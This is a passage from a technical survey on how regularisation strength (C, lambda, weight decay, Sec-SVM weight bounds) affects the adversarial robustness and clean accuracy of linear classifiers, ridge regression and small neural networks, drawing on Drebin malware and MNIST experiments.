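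The Drebin data set contains about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. An app counts as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. Experiments on these apps are useful for comparing settings of C, but because the data set was published in 2014, they are a poor guide to how well a detector would do against current malware.

Demontis and colleagues reduced roughly a million features to the 5,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and legitimate apps, which lowered detection by 2% on average. They trained the classifiers on 30,000 apps, kept 66,944 for testing and attacked 1,000 malicious apps in each repetition. The attacker could add up to 30 features but couldn't remove any, since removing part of a program may stop it from working.

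They set every detector's threshold to give false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps. Otherwise, a detector could seem robust only because it labelled more apps as malicious. The values of C and alpha were the same as for the digits, but there were five times as many training examples, so these values correspond to a λ about five times smaller. The table gives the share of malicious apps that each detector missed, again with the weak setting first.

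| Classifier | No attack | 5 added features | 10 added features | 30 added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 13%, 12% | 98%, 27% | 100%, 56% | 100%, 95% |
| Logistic regression | 7%, 7% | 84%, 57% | 97%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| Ridge classifier | 8%, 8% | 99%, 34% | 100%, 92% | 100%, 100% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 5%, 8% | 49%, 17% | 73%, 34% | 91%, 75% |

With five added features, the binomial tests again gave p-values below 0.01 for every algorithm. The benefit of strong regularisation shrank as the attacker added more features. A strongly regularised ridge classifier withstood most attacks that added five features, but attacks that added ten succeeded 92% of the time. Ridge with alpha = 10 did much better than logistic regression with C = 1 at five features but slightly worse at ten.

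Of the four, only the RBF SVM was visibly less accurate without an attack when strongly regularised, missing 8% of malicious apps instead of 5%. With five added features it missed 17% instead of 49%, so the two error curves cross somewhere below five. Which setting is safer for this detector depends on whether attackers will add even a few features.

Lowering C had not helped the linear SVM that Biggio and colleagues tested on PDF files. Their attacker could add the most effective keyword repeatedly, whereas an attacker can add each Drebin feature only once and must then use features with smaller weights. How a detector spreads its weight over the features therefore matters more on Drebin, which may partly explain why lowering C helped there.

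### What two settings per algorithm can show

Demontis and colleagues chose each pair of settings to have similar test accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much strong regularisation reduces accuracy. A C small enough to ruin a classifier's accuracy would not have met their criterion. The results support the part of the claim about robustness but barely test the part about accuracy.

Two settings also can't show whether robustness rises steadily as the penalty grows. An earlier version of the study, *On the Intriguing Connections of Regularization, Input Gradients and Transferability* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), used three values of C (0.01, 1 and 100) for both kinds of SVM, with 3,000 training digits and five repetitions. It averaged each model's error over all the budgets from 0 to 5, and reports that vulnerability changed consistently with regularisation within each family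 of classifiers. The pattern was the same on the Drebin data, where it used a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.5%. So the direction of the effect didn't depend on one choice of training size or threshold. However, neighbouring values of C differ by a factor of 100, and the best value could lie anywhere between them.

Comparisons across algorithms are much less informative. On the digits, the ridge classifier with alpha = 10 had ten times the λ of the logistic regression with C = 1, but its error at ε = 1 was 83%, compared with 60% for the logistic regression. Within each algorithm, the strongly regularised model had smaller input gradients and was less vulnerable. For example, the study's conference slides, by Demontis and colleagues, give the RBF SVM's average gradient size as 0.16 at C = 100 and 0.08 at C = 1. The relationship between gradient size and vulnerability was not consistent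 across algorithms. The ridge classifier with alpha = 1 had the highest error on the digits at ε = 1, although the logistic regression with C = 10 had larger gradients.

A likely explanation is that the logistic loss keeps falling as correct scores grow larger, while ridge regression keeps scores near +1 and −1. A logistic model can therefore have steeper scores than a ridge model even when its boundary is further from the data.

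Even within one algorithm, the stronger penalty changed the gradients and the boundary together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of gradient size.

### Spreading the weights evenly

Lowering C discourages a large total of squared weights, but it doesn't stop the detector from relying heavily on one feature. For Drebin, Demontis and colleagues proposed limiting each weight separately. Their classifier, Sec-SVM, minimises the ordinary SVM objective subject to

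$$w_k^{\mathrm{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\mathrm{ub}}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,d,$$

where the lower and upper bounds can differ from feature to feature.

To see why this might help, suppose two detectors each have ten features that count in an app's favour, with weights whose sizes add up to 5. In the first detector the sizes are 2, 1 and eight times 0.25, and in the second they are all 0.5. A malicious app with a score of 2.5 and none of these features can evade the first detector by adding the two with the largest weights, which brings its score to −0.5, but it must add six features to evade the second.

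The l2 penalty is also smaller for the second detector, because its squared weights add up to 2.5 instead of 5.5, so lowering C also tends to make the weights more even. However, an SVM can still end up with uneven weights if they reduce the training loss by enough, whereas Sec-SVM's bounds hold regardless of the loss.

Demontis and colleagues justify the bounds by looking at how far each change can lower the score. If an attacker changes $m$ binary features, and $|w_{(1)}|, |w_{(2)}|, \dots$ are the sizes of the weights from largest to smallest, then

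$$\frac{\text{total drop in score}}{m} \;\le\; \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}|w_{(k)}| \;\le\; \|w\|_\infty .$$

Capping the largest weight limits the average effect of a change. This agrees with the rule that the l-infinity norm is the matching penalty for an l1 budget.

Shrinking all of a detector's weights would also make it look more robust by the inequality alone, but would give no protection. Demontis and colleagues therefore first scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. The largest absolute value is then 1 if a single feature has all the weight, and $1/d$ if all $d$ weights are the same size, which is 0.0002 for 5,000 features.

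Spreading the weights evenly still doesn't guarantee robustness, because the number of changes the attacker needs also depends on the malicious app's initial score, and capping the weights of suspicious features can lower that score. Setting different bounds for different features can reduce this problem. For example, an attacker can't remove a permission that the malware needs, so the detector can safely give that permission a large weight towards "malicious". Tight bounds matter mainly for features that the attacker can add or remove.

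Training Sec-SVM is only slightly more complicated than training an ordinary SVM. It uses stochastic gradient descent, and after each step it moves any weight that has crossed a bound back to that bound. The problem remains convex, so the bounds don't introduce poor local minima.

Demontis and colleagues also chose C and the bounds to maximise clean accuracy plus a multiple of accuracy under simulated white-box attacks, averaged over attacks that change one feature, two features and so on up to a maximum. Ordinary cross-validation uses only clean accuracy. Their procedure would also work for choosing C in an ordinary SVM. It requires the defender to decide in advance how many changes to prepare for and how much clean accuracy to give up for them.

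In tests, changing two features reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM fell to that level only after 15 changes. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) likewise describes the number of added features needed to fool the original Drebin as negligible.

Sec-SVM also offered some protection against DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises an app's code but isn't designed to evade a particular detector. One of DexGuard's methods encrypts text strings, which tends to remove network addresses from the features that Drebin extracts. A detector that relies on many features is probably affected less when a few of them disappear.

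### Security against sparsity

A drawback of even weights is that they make the detector dense. As the bounds of Sec-SVM tighten, more of the weights end up at a bound and few remain at zero. The decisions of a sparse detector, in which most weights are zero, can be explained with fewer features. This is an advantage for Drebin, which shows users the features that contributed most to its verdict. But an attacker may need to change only a few of those features to evade a sparse detector.

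*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposes the octagonal norm as a compromise. It is a weighted sum of the l1 and l-infinity norms of the weights. The l1 part sets the weights of less useful features to zero, and the l-infinity part evens out the remaining weights. For two features, weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same l1 norm, but the second pair has half the l-infinity norm. Giving the l-infinity part more influence therefore lowers the penalty on the even pair relative to the other. Changing the proportions moves the classifier between using few features and spreading weight evenly.

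Sparse weights help against l-infinity attacks and are a weakness mainly when the attacker makes a few large changes, as in malware.

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) makes each input sparse before passing it to a linear classifier, and shows through theoretical analysis and experiments on MNIST that this reduces the effect of l-infinity attacks. Because the method changes the input rather than the penalty on the weights, it doesn't conflict with the finding that malware detectors benefit from even weights.

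### From feature lists to working apps

The Drebin attacks with five or ten added features alter a list of ones and zeros, and a real attacker would then have to build an app that matches the altered list. Adding features is usually the easier part of this. Demontis and colleagues explain that an attacker can request extra permissions in the manifest without affecting what the app does, or add a network address or a system call in a method that the app never uses. Adding unused methods fails if the detector examines only code that can run. The attacker then has to insert calls into working code, where they may have side effects.

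Removing features is harder. An app loses functions when it loses permissions, and encrypting a suspicious system call may require other calls that also look suspicious. Android also checks an app's integrity while it runs and closes the app if a call receives the wrong type of value. This is why it helps to make the attacker change many features. A detector that requires 15 changes instead of two could be considerably safer in practice, even if an attacker who can make unlimited changes would eventually evade both.

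*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) tests this reasoning with an attack that modifies real Android apps, and it reports evading both Drebin and Sec-SVM. Its version of Sec-SVM limits every weight to the same maximum size, chosen by a search over possible values, and cuts weights back to that maximum at each training step. Demontis and colleagues confirmed that the implementation was correct, so an implementation error is unlikely to explain the result. Similarly sized weights may still force an attacker to make more changes, but not enough to prevent evasion here. More recent research in this direction includes *DroidBreaker* (2026), which concerns practical attacks on Android malware detectors that keep the modified apps functional.

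## When stronger regularisation costs accuracy

The second half of the claim about regularisation is that the extra robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. Demontis and colleagues barely tested this in their digit and malware experiments, because they chose weak and strong settings that were about equally accurate. Testing it requires a definition of a trade-off. Two settings of the same algorithm trade off, at a stated norm and budget, if one has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy. If one setting is better on both, there is no trade-off and no reason to use the other.

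By this definition, the two RBF SVMs in the Android malware experiment show a trade-off at a budget of five added features. The two linear SVMs do not, because the one with the smaller C did better both with and without the attack.

### Three ranges of strength

Suppose we raise λ from near zero and plot clean and robust accuracy against it. In the simplest case each curve rises to a single peak and then falls, and the clean peak comes first. The two peaks divide the settings into three ranges:

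- Below the clean optimum the penalty is too weak. The model fits noise in its training data, and raising λ improves both accuracies.
- Between the clean optimum and the robust optimum, raising λ improves robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Any two settings in this range trade off.
- Above the robust optimum the penalty is too strong, and raising λ lowers both.

Some of these ranges can be empty. The earlier two-feature example assumed unlimited training data, so there was no noise to fit, the clean optimum was at λ = 0, and the first range was empty. If both curves peak at the same λ, the middle range is empty and stronger regularisation reduces accuracy only beyond that value.

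One experimenter can find that stronger regularisation doesn't reduce accuracy while another, using the same data, finds that it reduces accuracy a lot, because they started from different strengths. Comparing only two settings is risky for a similar reason. If one setting is far too weak and the other far too strong, one may well be more accurate and the other more robust, although nobody should use either.

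### Ridge regression with more features than examples

In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study a case where a trade-off is rather surprising. Each input has $d$ independent, standard normal features, and its label is exactly $w_\star\cdot x$, where the true weight vector $w_\star$ has length 1. There are fewer training examples than features. Since this is regression, average squared error (the risk) replaces accuracy, and lower is better.

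The attacker may move a test input by an l2 distance of up to ε, but only in directions orthogonal to the true weights $w_\star$, which never changes the correct label. A model with these weights would have zero risk with or without an attack, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle, and any trade-off must come from the shortage of data.

Write $R$ for the standard risk, meaning the risk on unmodified inputs, and $P$ for the squared length of the part of $w$ that is orthogonal to $w_\star$. The error on an unmodified input is $(w-w_\star)\cdot x$, which is normally distributed with variance $R$. The attacker can shift the prediction by $\varepsilon\sqrt P$ and chooses the direction that makes the error larger. Squaring and averaging gives the robust risk:

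$$R_\varepsilon = R+\varepsilon^2P+\sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,P\,R}.$$

The standard risk is the sum of two errors, $R=(1-w\cdot w_\star)^2+P$. The first, the parallel error, measures how far the model falls short along the true direction. The second, $P$, is the orthogonal error. The two errors count equally without an attack, but an attack adds weight to the orthogonal error.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives both quantities for ridge regression when $d$ and $n$ are large and $d/n$ approaches a fixed ratio γ (here a ratio, not the width of a kernel). With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$,

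$$R_\lambda=\sigma^2\gamma\big(m(\lambda)+\lambda m'(\lambda)\big)-\lambda^2m'(\lambda),\qquad P_\lambda=R_\lambda-\lambda^2m(\lambda)^2,$$

$$m(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2+4\gamma\lambda}-(1-\gamma+\lambda)}{2\gamma\lambda}.$$

The function $m$, with derivative $m'$, summarises how the variance of random data spreads over its principal directions, and λ is again alpha/$n$. Simulations with 1,000 examples closely matched the theorem's predictions.

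The table is the present author's calculation from the theorem, for four times as many features as examples, ε = 0.4 and no noise.

| λ | Parallel error | Orthogonal error | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.562 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.112 | 0.766 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.058 | 0.808 | 0.955 |
| 10 | 0.869 | 0.016 | 0.885 | 0.964 |

The standard risk rises throughout as λ increases, so it is lowest at the weakest possible penalty. The robust risk falls until λ is about 3.6 and then rises, so increasing λ up to that point improves robustness but raises the standard risk. The gain in robustness is modest in absolute terms. A model that predicts zero for every input has a risk of 1 on both measures. Under attack, the unregularised model does worse than that, and the best ridge model does only slightly better.

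A penalty helps here even without noise to suppress, because with a quarter as many examples as features, the training inputs span only a quarter of the directions. As λ goes to zero, ridge regression returns the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, which is the projection of $w_\star$ onto those directions. This projection has about a quarter of the squared length of $w_\star$, and its component along $w_\star$ is also 1/4, so the parallel error is $(3/4)^2$. The rest of the projection has squared length $1/4-1/16=3/16$ and points in directions unrelated to the label. These are the two errors in the first row.

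Multiplying the projection by a number $c$ slightly below 1 makes the standard risk $1-c/2+c^2/4$. Its slope at $c=1$ is zero, so a little shrinkage barely raises the risk. The orthogonal error is $3c^2/16$ and falls immediately. Because an attack puts extra weight on that error, some shrinkage always helps against an attacker. Donhauser and colleagues also find that the best λ grows with the ratio of features to examples.

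This result seems to conflict slightly with one from Ribeiro and colleagues, who proved that the shortest exact fit is also the best solution on attacked *training* data, up to a threshold attack budget. Both results are correct, because the exact fit has no training error for the attacker to enlarge but has plenty of error on new inputs. A practitioner who chose λ using attacked training data could therefore easily choose one that is too small.

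### The same example with noise

Adding label noise with a variance of 0.2 produces all three ranges. The author again calculated the figures from Theorem 3.1, with γ = 4.

| λ | Standard risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.1 | Robust risk, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.817 | 0.892 | 1.148 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.859 | 1.054 |
| 1.5 | 0.804 | 0.855 | 1.021 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 0.863 | 0.992 |
| 8.5 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.977 |
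| 20 | 0.928 | 0.942 | 0.982 |

The standard risk is lowest at λ = 0.8, and up to that point a stronger penalty improves every column. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.4, robust risk is lowest near λ = 8.5, so raising λ from 0.8 to 8.5 reduces robust risk but increases standard risk, and raising it further increases both. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.1, robust risk is lowest at about λ = 1.5. Somebody who chose λ = 8.5 for the stronger attacker but faced the weaker one would have had lower standard and robust risk with λ = 0.8.

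### Does unlimited data remove the trade-off?

In the noiseless version of this model, the trade-off disappears with enough data, because the examples then determine $w_\star$. If the attacker can also move inputs along $w_\star$, a trade-off can remain however much data there is. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) studies standard and adversarial risk in Gaussian regression with this kind of attacker.

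Shrinking the weights can reduce adversarial risk while increasing standard risk. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25 and the l2 budget is 0.4, and that risk now includes the noise in the test labels. The true weights have a standard risk of 0.25 and an adversarial risk of about 0.73. Shrinking them to 80% of their size raises the standard risk to 0.29 and lowers the adversarial risk to about 0.67. The true weights give the most accurate predictions possible without an attack, but their larger size lets an attacker shift the prediction further.

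*Robust Linear Regression* (2023) credits the earlier paper with computing exact Pareto curves, which show the pairs of risks where lowering one must raise the other. It extends the analysis to more general attack norms and finds a threshold on the standard risk for each attack strength. A model whose standard risk is above the threshold can become more robust without losing accuracy, but a very accurate model may have to lose some.

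### Shrinkage that does nothing for a classifier

The ridge figures do not apply to classifiers, because halving all the weights can improve a regression model's predictions but changes none of a classifier's labels.

In the noiseless example, halving the shortest exact fit gives a standard risk of 0.813 and a robust risk of 0.945. Ridge at its best λ does slightly worse on both, with 0.818 and 0.955. The penalty helps there by shrinking the weights. It does not turn them towards $w_\star$, since the angle between $w$ and $w_\star$ is 60 degrees when λ is close to zero and 61 degrees when λ is 3. If we used the signs of these scores as class labels, the stronger penalty would not improve robustness.

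### A case where the penalty improves both risks

Donhauser and colleagues also studied a classifier, for which the trade-off disappeared. They trained logistic regression with a ridge penalty on inputs perturbed by an l-infinity attacker. The true label depended only on the sign of the first feature. With eight times as many features as examples and ε = 0.1, a moderate penalty gave lower clean and robust errors than a penalty approaching zero. Stopping gradient descent early had a similar effect.

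Both test errors rose as λ fell, even though the smallest margin of the weakly regularised models kept increasing. These models classified every training point correctly, even under attack.

Donhauser and colleagues repeated the training with perturbations that leave the true score unchanged, and a vanishing penalty was still worse than a moderate one. They did this to rule out label noise from the attack as the cause, since at ε = 0.1 an unrestricted attacker can push about 8% of the inputs across the true boundary, making their labels wrong. They also prove that, as $d$ and $n$ grow, clean and robust error converge to values they can compute, and those values show the same benefit from regularisation.

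Their explanation starts, like Tanay and Griffin's for ordinary linear classifiers, from the nearly straight loss at large λ. Apart from constants, training then minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\,\|w_\perp\|_1 ,$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ orthogonal to the true weights. (This is the version in which the attacker leaves the true score unchanged.) This rewards a large average margin and charges for spreading weight over many irrelevant features. When λ is close to zero, training instead maximises the smallest margin. In high dimensions the training points are almost orthogonal to each other, so widening the margin of every last one of them requires weight on many features, and an l-infinity attacker can exploit all of these at once.

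Donhauser and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. In their simulations, the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm of the weights rose and fell with the robust error, as it should if the conjecture is right. Another experiment also fits it. Flipping a moderate share of the training labels made the unregularised classifier *more* robust, apparently because it could no longer separate the data and so could not maximise the smallest margin. (They don't recommend this, and the best ridge penalty still did better.)

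The result may not generalise, because the true classifier used a single feature, which is the ideal case for a method that favours sparse weights. If the label depended a little on every feature, favouring sparse weights might well reduce accuracy.

### What decides the trade-off in a linear classifier

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derives exact error rates for adversarial training with an l2 penalty when the number of examples and the number of features grow in proportion. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) extends these results to other penalties.

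Both papers write robust error as clean error plus boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach. If the features are independent standard normal variables and the labels have no noise, the clean error is the angle between $w$ and $w_\star$ divided by 180 degrees. The boundary error depends on this angle and on

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\|w\|_q}{\|w\|_2},$$

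the distance the attacker can shift the score, measured in standard deviations of the score. The overall size of the weights cancels out.

For an l2 attacker, $q$ is 2 and the ratio is always 1. Robust error then depends only on the angle, and a smaller angle lowers both errors. The same λ is therefore best for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy at every budget, so the middle range is empty. Similarly, Tanner and colleagues report that all kinds of adversarial training perform the same when there is plenty of data and only one type of feature.

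A trade-off requires a further condition, such as features of different kinds or an attacker who uses a different norm. Tanner and colleagues divide the features into blocks that differ in variance, in how easily the attacker can change them and in how relevant they are to the label. Adversarial training can then protect the classifier in some directions without any loss of accuracy, but in others the protection reduces accuracy. The two-feature example has a direction where protection reduces accuracy, because its less robust feature is also informative.

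For an l-infinity attacker the ratio is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. With 100 features, it is 1 if a single feature has all the weight and 10 if all the weights are equal. A budget of 0.1 therefore shifts the score by between 0.1 and 1 standard deviation. Two classifiers at the same angle from the true direction have the same clean error but can differ greatly in robustness.

### The best penalty for each kind of attack

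The ratio involves the dual norm of the weights, so a penalty in that norm should work best. Vilucchio and colleagues tested this by training classifiers against l-infinity attacks with l1, l2 and l3 penalties, each at its own best λ. The l1 penalty, whose norm is the dual of l-infinity, beat the l2 penalty when examples were scarce and the attack budget was large. With very little data, the boundary error approached zero under the l1 penalty but not under the others.

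The matching penalty is not always the best, however. On Gaussian data without an attack, they expect the l2 penalty to give the most accurate classifier. To see what happens between these extremes, they penalised $\sum_j|w_j|^r$ for different values of $r$, with one training example per feature. As the attack budget grew, the best $r$ moved smoothly from 2 (the l2 penalty) down to 1 (the l1 penalty). So the type of penalty, like its strength, should depend on the attack one is worried about.

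They also considered attacks in which changes in some directions use less of the budget than changes in others. The penalty in the dual norm again gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with the budget. A theoretical bound on the gap between robust error in training and on new data suggests why. The bound has one term for ordinary overfitting and another that multiplies ε by the largest dual norm the penalty allows. Both terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the choice of penalty should matter less when data are plentiful.

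A later paper, by Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, asks how much of this vulnerability remains if the attacker must leave the true score unchanged, as in the example by Donhauser and colleagues. An l2 attacker of this kind can flip a classifier's label for $x$ if and only if

$$\varepsilon\,\|w_\perp\|_2\ge|w\cdot x| .$$

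With independent standard normal features and ε = 0.4, such an attack can succeed on about 27% of inputs if the classifier is 60 degrees from the truth, and on about 16% if it is 30 degrees away.

A defender can reduce the left-hand side by bringing $w$ closer to the truth, which usually requires more data, or by penalising the norm dual to the attack. In their model, when data is limited, even the best possible method leaves some angle between $w$ and the truth, and therefore some vulnerability, whatever the value of λ. These results all assume Gaussian inputs and linear classifiers, so they are more useful for choosing which penalties to try than for predicting a particular λ.

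### Adversarial training changes the best lambda

Training on attacked inputs also limits a model's weights, in addition to λ. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses least-squares regression trained by SGD against l2 attacks. With Gaussian inputs and many features, the risk evolves as in ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive l2 penalty, up to constants that don't depend on the number of features. When training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression.

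We can estimate the strength of this hidden penalty when the learning rate is very small. Let $s$ be the typical size of the prediction error (its standard deviation), and let ε be the training budget. Comparing gradients as before, adversarial training has the same solution as ridge regression with

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;s/\|w\|_2}{1+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\|w\|_2/s}.$$

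For a weight norm of 1 and a budget of 0.4, this is about 0.20 if $s$ is 0.5 and 0.36 if $s$ is 1. Any explicit λ comes on top of this, so a λ that was best for ordinary training may be too strong once adversarial training begins. For their classifiers, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro accordingly tune λ and the training budget together. (In neural networks, where robust overfitting complicates matters, no such formula exists.)

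### Choosing the strength on attacked data

Ordinary cross-validation uses unmodified data, so it finds the best λ for clean data. In the noisy ridge example, it would choose λ = 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 would then cause a risk of 1.054, compared with 0.977 at the best λ against that attacker. Donhauser and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing λ using the true data distribution, which nobody has in practice. A defender can instead attack the validation data at the budget they are concerned about. Demontis and colleagues did something similar when they chose C for Sec-SVM.

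The sweep goes as follows.

1. Fix the attacker before looking at any results. This means choosing a norm, a budget in the original units of the features, and any rules about which features the attacker can change. Choose two or three budgets around the most plausible one.
2. Set aside a test set. Divide the remaining data into training and validation parts, or into folds.
3. Choose a grid of strengths in even multiples, for example λ = 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and so on. Start where the penalty hardly affects the model and continue until clean accuracy has clearly dropped. For an SVM, C runs in the opposite direction.
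4. Train one model per strength and keep everything else fixed, including the scaling of the features and the width of any kernel. If either of those is also open to choice, repeat the whole sweep for each option.
5. If the application limits false alarms, adjust each model's threshold to the same false-alarm rate on unmodified validation data.
6. Measure clean accuracy, then attack every model separately. An attack computed on one model and reused on the others would be a transfer attack and would make the others look too robust.
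7. Plot clean and robust accuracy against strength. Discard the settings that another setting beats on both.
8. Decide how much clean accuracy the application can give up, and take the most robust of the remaining settings within that limit.
9. Retrain at the chosen λ on all the data except the test set. With five-fold cross-validation, keeping λ the same means multiplying C by 0.8, since the final model has more examples. Then measure clean and robust accuracy once on the test set.

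For a linear classifier, step 6 needs no search because the distance formula gives robust accuracy on the validation inputs at any budget, provided no other limits apply to the features. If training used rescaled features, the weights must first be converted back to the original units, or the budget will mean something different for each feature. For kernel machines and networks, each model needs a strong white-box attack with several starting points. A weak attack is worse than a noisy measurement here because its failures may depend on λ, so the comparison could favour a value of λ that makes the attack fail without making the model more robust.

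The measurement also has sampling error. With 1,000 validation inputs and a robust accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which may be larger than the difference in robust accuracy between neighbouring strengths. Testing all the models on the same inputs and averaging over folds makes the comparison less noisy. Where the curve is flat within the trade-off range, the weaker penalty is usually the sensible choice because it loses less clean accuracy for practically the same robustness.

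The theory can restrict attacks to changes that preserve the true label, but a defender cannot do this in validation because the true rule is unknown. At a large budget, some attacked inputs will really belong to the other class, and the sweep will favour models that misclassify them. Inspecting a sample of the attacked inputs is worthwhile before trusting the selected λ.

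## Weight decay in ordinarily trained neural networks

Most of the evidence on weight decay and robustness comes from small networks that classify handwritten digits. In those networks, a larger weight decay coefficient usually makes white-box attacks harder. There is much less evidence for larger networks, and normalisation layers change how weight decay works.

### Small networks on digits and malware

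Demontis and colleagues trained a small network to tell 8s from 9s on MNIST, using a range of weight decay coefficients. As the coefficient rose, the average size of the input gradients fell, and so did the error under white-box attack.

They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, ten times each with weight decay of 0 and 0.01. As with the other algorithms, the weakly regularised version had the higher error in all ten repetitions when the attack had an l2 budget of 1. The result was the same for Android malware when the attacker added five features to each app. Those networks had 200 hidden units, and the stronger weight decay was 0.005.

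Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits, once with a weight decay of 0.0001 and once with 0.1. Fooling the network with the higher weight decay took larger l2 perturbations, which also looked more meaningful to people. They concluded that strong weight decay helps in simple setups but is not a complete solution.

### Logistic regression on 3s and 7s

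The most striking figures come from logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single-layer network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 99% of digits at an l-infinity budget of 0.25. Galloway and colleagues reduced this error rate to 59% in their 2018 paper, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%.

Weight decay probably explains little of that reduction. Galloway and colleagues started training from the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the nearest-centroid direction, instead of from random weights. These starting weights alone gave an error of about 60% under attack. Training then ran for 10,000 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so no weight could move much further than 0.1 in total.

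They also trained models from random weights, which is a better test of the penalty. The table gives their error rates.

| Starting weights | Penalty | Clean error | Error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' model | none reported | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of class means | none, no training | 5.2% | 60% |
| Difference of class means | l2, 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random | l2, 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
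| Random | l1, 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |

An l2 penalty on its own lowered the error under attack by 35 percentage points and raised clean error by about 2.4 points. This agrees with the theory for linear classifiers, because Galloway and colleagues report that training with an l2 penalty produces weights close to the difference of the class means. The l1 penalty did better still, as expected against an l-infinity attacker.

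With an l1 coefficient of 32, the error under attack fell to 25%. Galloway and colleagues doubted that such a model was generally robust. Strong l1 penalties and training on l-infinity attacks both concentrated the weights on a few pixels, so an attacker who can set a few pixels to any value can exploit the largest weights. In their tests, the model with the l2 penalty and the class-mean start was reasonably robust to both kinds of attack.

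Some of the remaining errors may be due to ambiguous images rather than a flaw in the classifier. Galloway and colleagues showed digits that they had perturbed within the budget of 0.25, using the gradient of the model with the class-mean start. The average digit of the other class was clearly visible in these images, which they considered ambiguous even for people.

### Two hidden layers, with and without batch normalisation

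The clearest measurements for a network with hidden layers come from *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. Its main subject is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's values to a fixed mean and variance over a batch of examples. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with two hidden layers on enlarged MNIST images, with and without batch normalisation after one of those layers, and with and without weight decay. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a 100-step l-infinity attack.

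| Image width | Batch normalisation | Clean, no decay | Clean, with decay | Attacked, no decay | Attacked, with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | no | 98.2% | 97.6% | 53.2% | 87.9% |
| 56 pixels | yes | 98.2% | 96.2% | 8.6% | 66.2% |
| 84 pixels | no | 98.3% | 97.0% | 47.6% | 87.9% |
| 84 pixels | yes | 98.3% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% |

Without batch normalisation, weight decay raised robust accuracy by 35 to 40 points and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. With batch normalisation, robust accuracy rose by almost 60 points, but clean accuracy fell by 2 points on the smaller images and 5 on the larger ones. All four comparisons are trade-offs as defined in the previous section.

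Weight decay also removed the effect of image size. Without it, and without batch normalisation, robust accuracy was 66.7% at the original width of 28 pixels and fell as the images grew. With it, robust accuracy was the same at 56 and 84 pixels. (The coefficients came from a linear model that Galloway and colleagues had tuned separately for each image size.)

These tests used a small budget of 0.1 on pixels rescaled to variance 1, or about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. The attack was also fairly weak. Each of its 100 steps changed a pixel by 0.001, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. A stronger attack would probably lower all the robust accuracies, though not necessarily by the same amount.

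### Colour photographs

Galloway and colleagues also tested weight decay on CIFAR-10 in 2018. They used a network with three convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and no normalisation, and trained it with and without an l2 penalty of 0.001. Both versions seem to have had adversarial training after the first 50 epochs, so this is not strictly a test of weight decay under ordinary training.

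The penalty usually raised accuracy under a 20-step projected-gradient attack by 3 to 6 percentage points at l-infinity budgets below 16/255. The largest gain was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the network without the penalty did better, although its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. Training used Adam, which applies an l2 penalty unevenly, so decoupled weight decay might have given a different result.

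These gains are far smaller than those on MNIST. The coefficients, architectures and budgets all differ, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the harder task.

Galloway and colleagues also compared their small network with a much larger, adversarially trained WideResNet from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The WideResNet was more accurate under small l-infinity attacks, but the small network was more accurate above about 40/255. When they swapped 26% of the pixels at random, the small network with weight decay classified 63.1% of images correctly and the WideResNet 31.7%. But the small network had 0.4% as many parameters and an eighth of the depth, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of weight decay.

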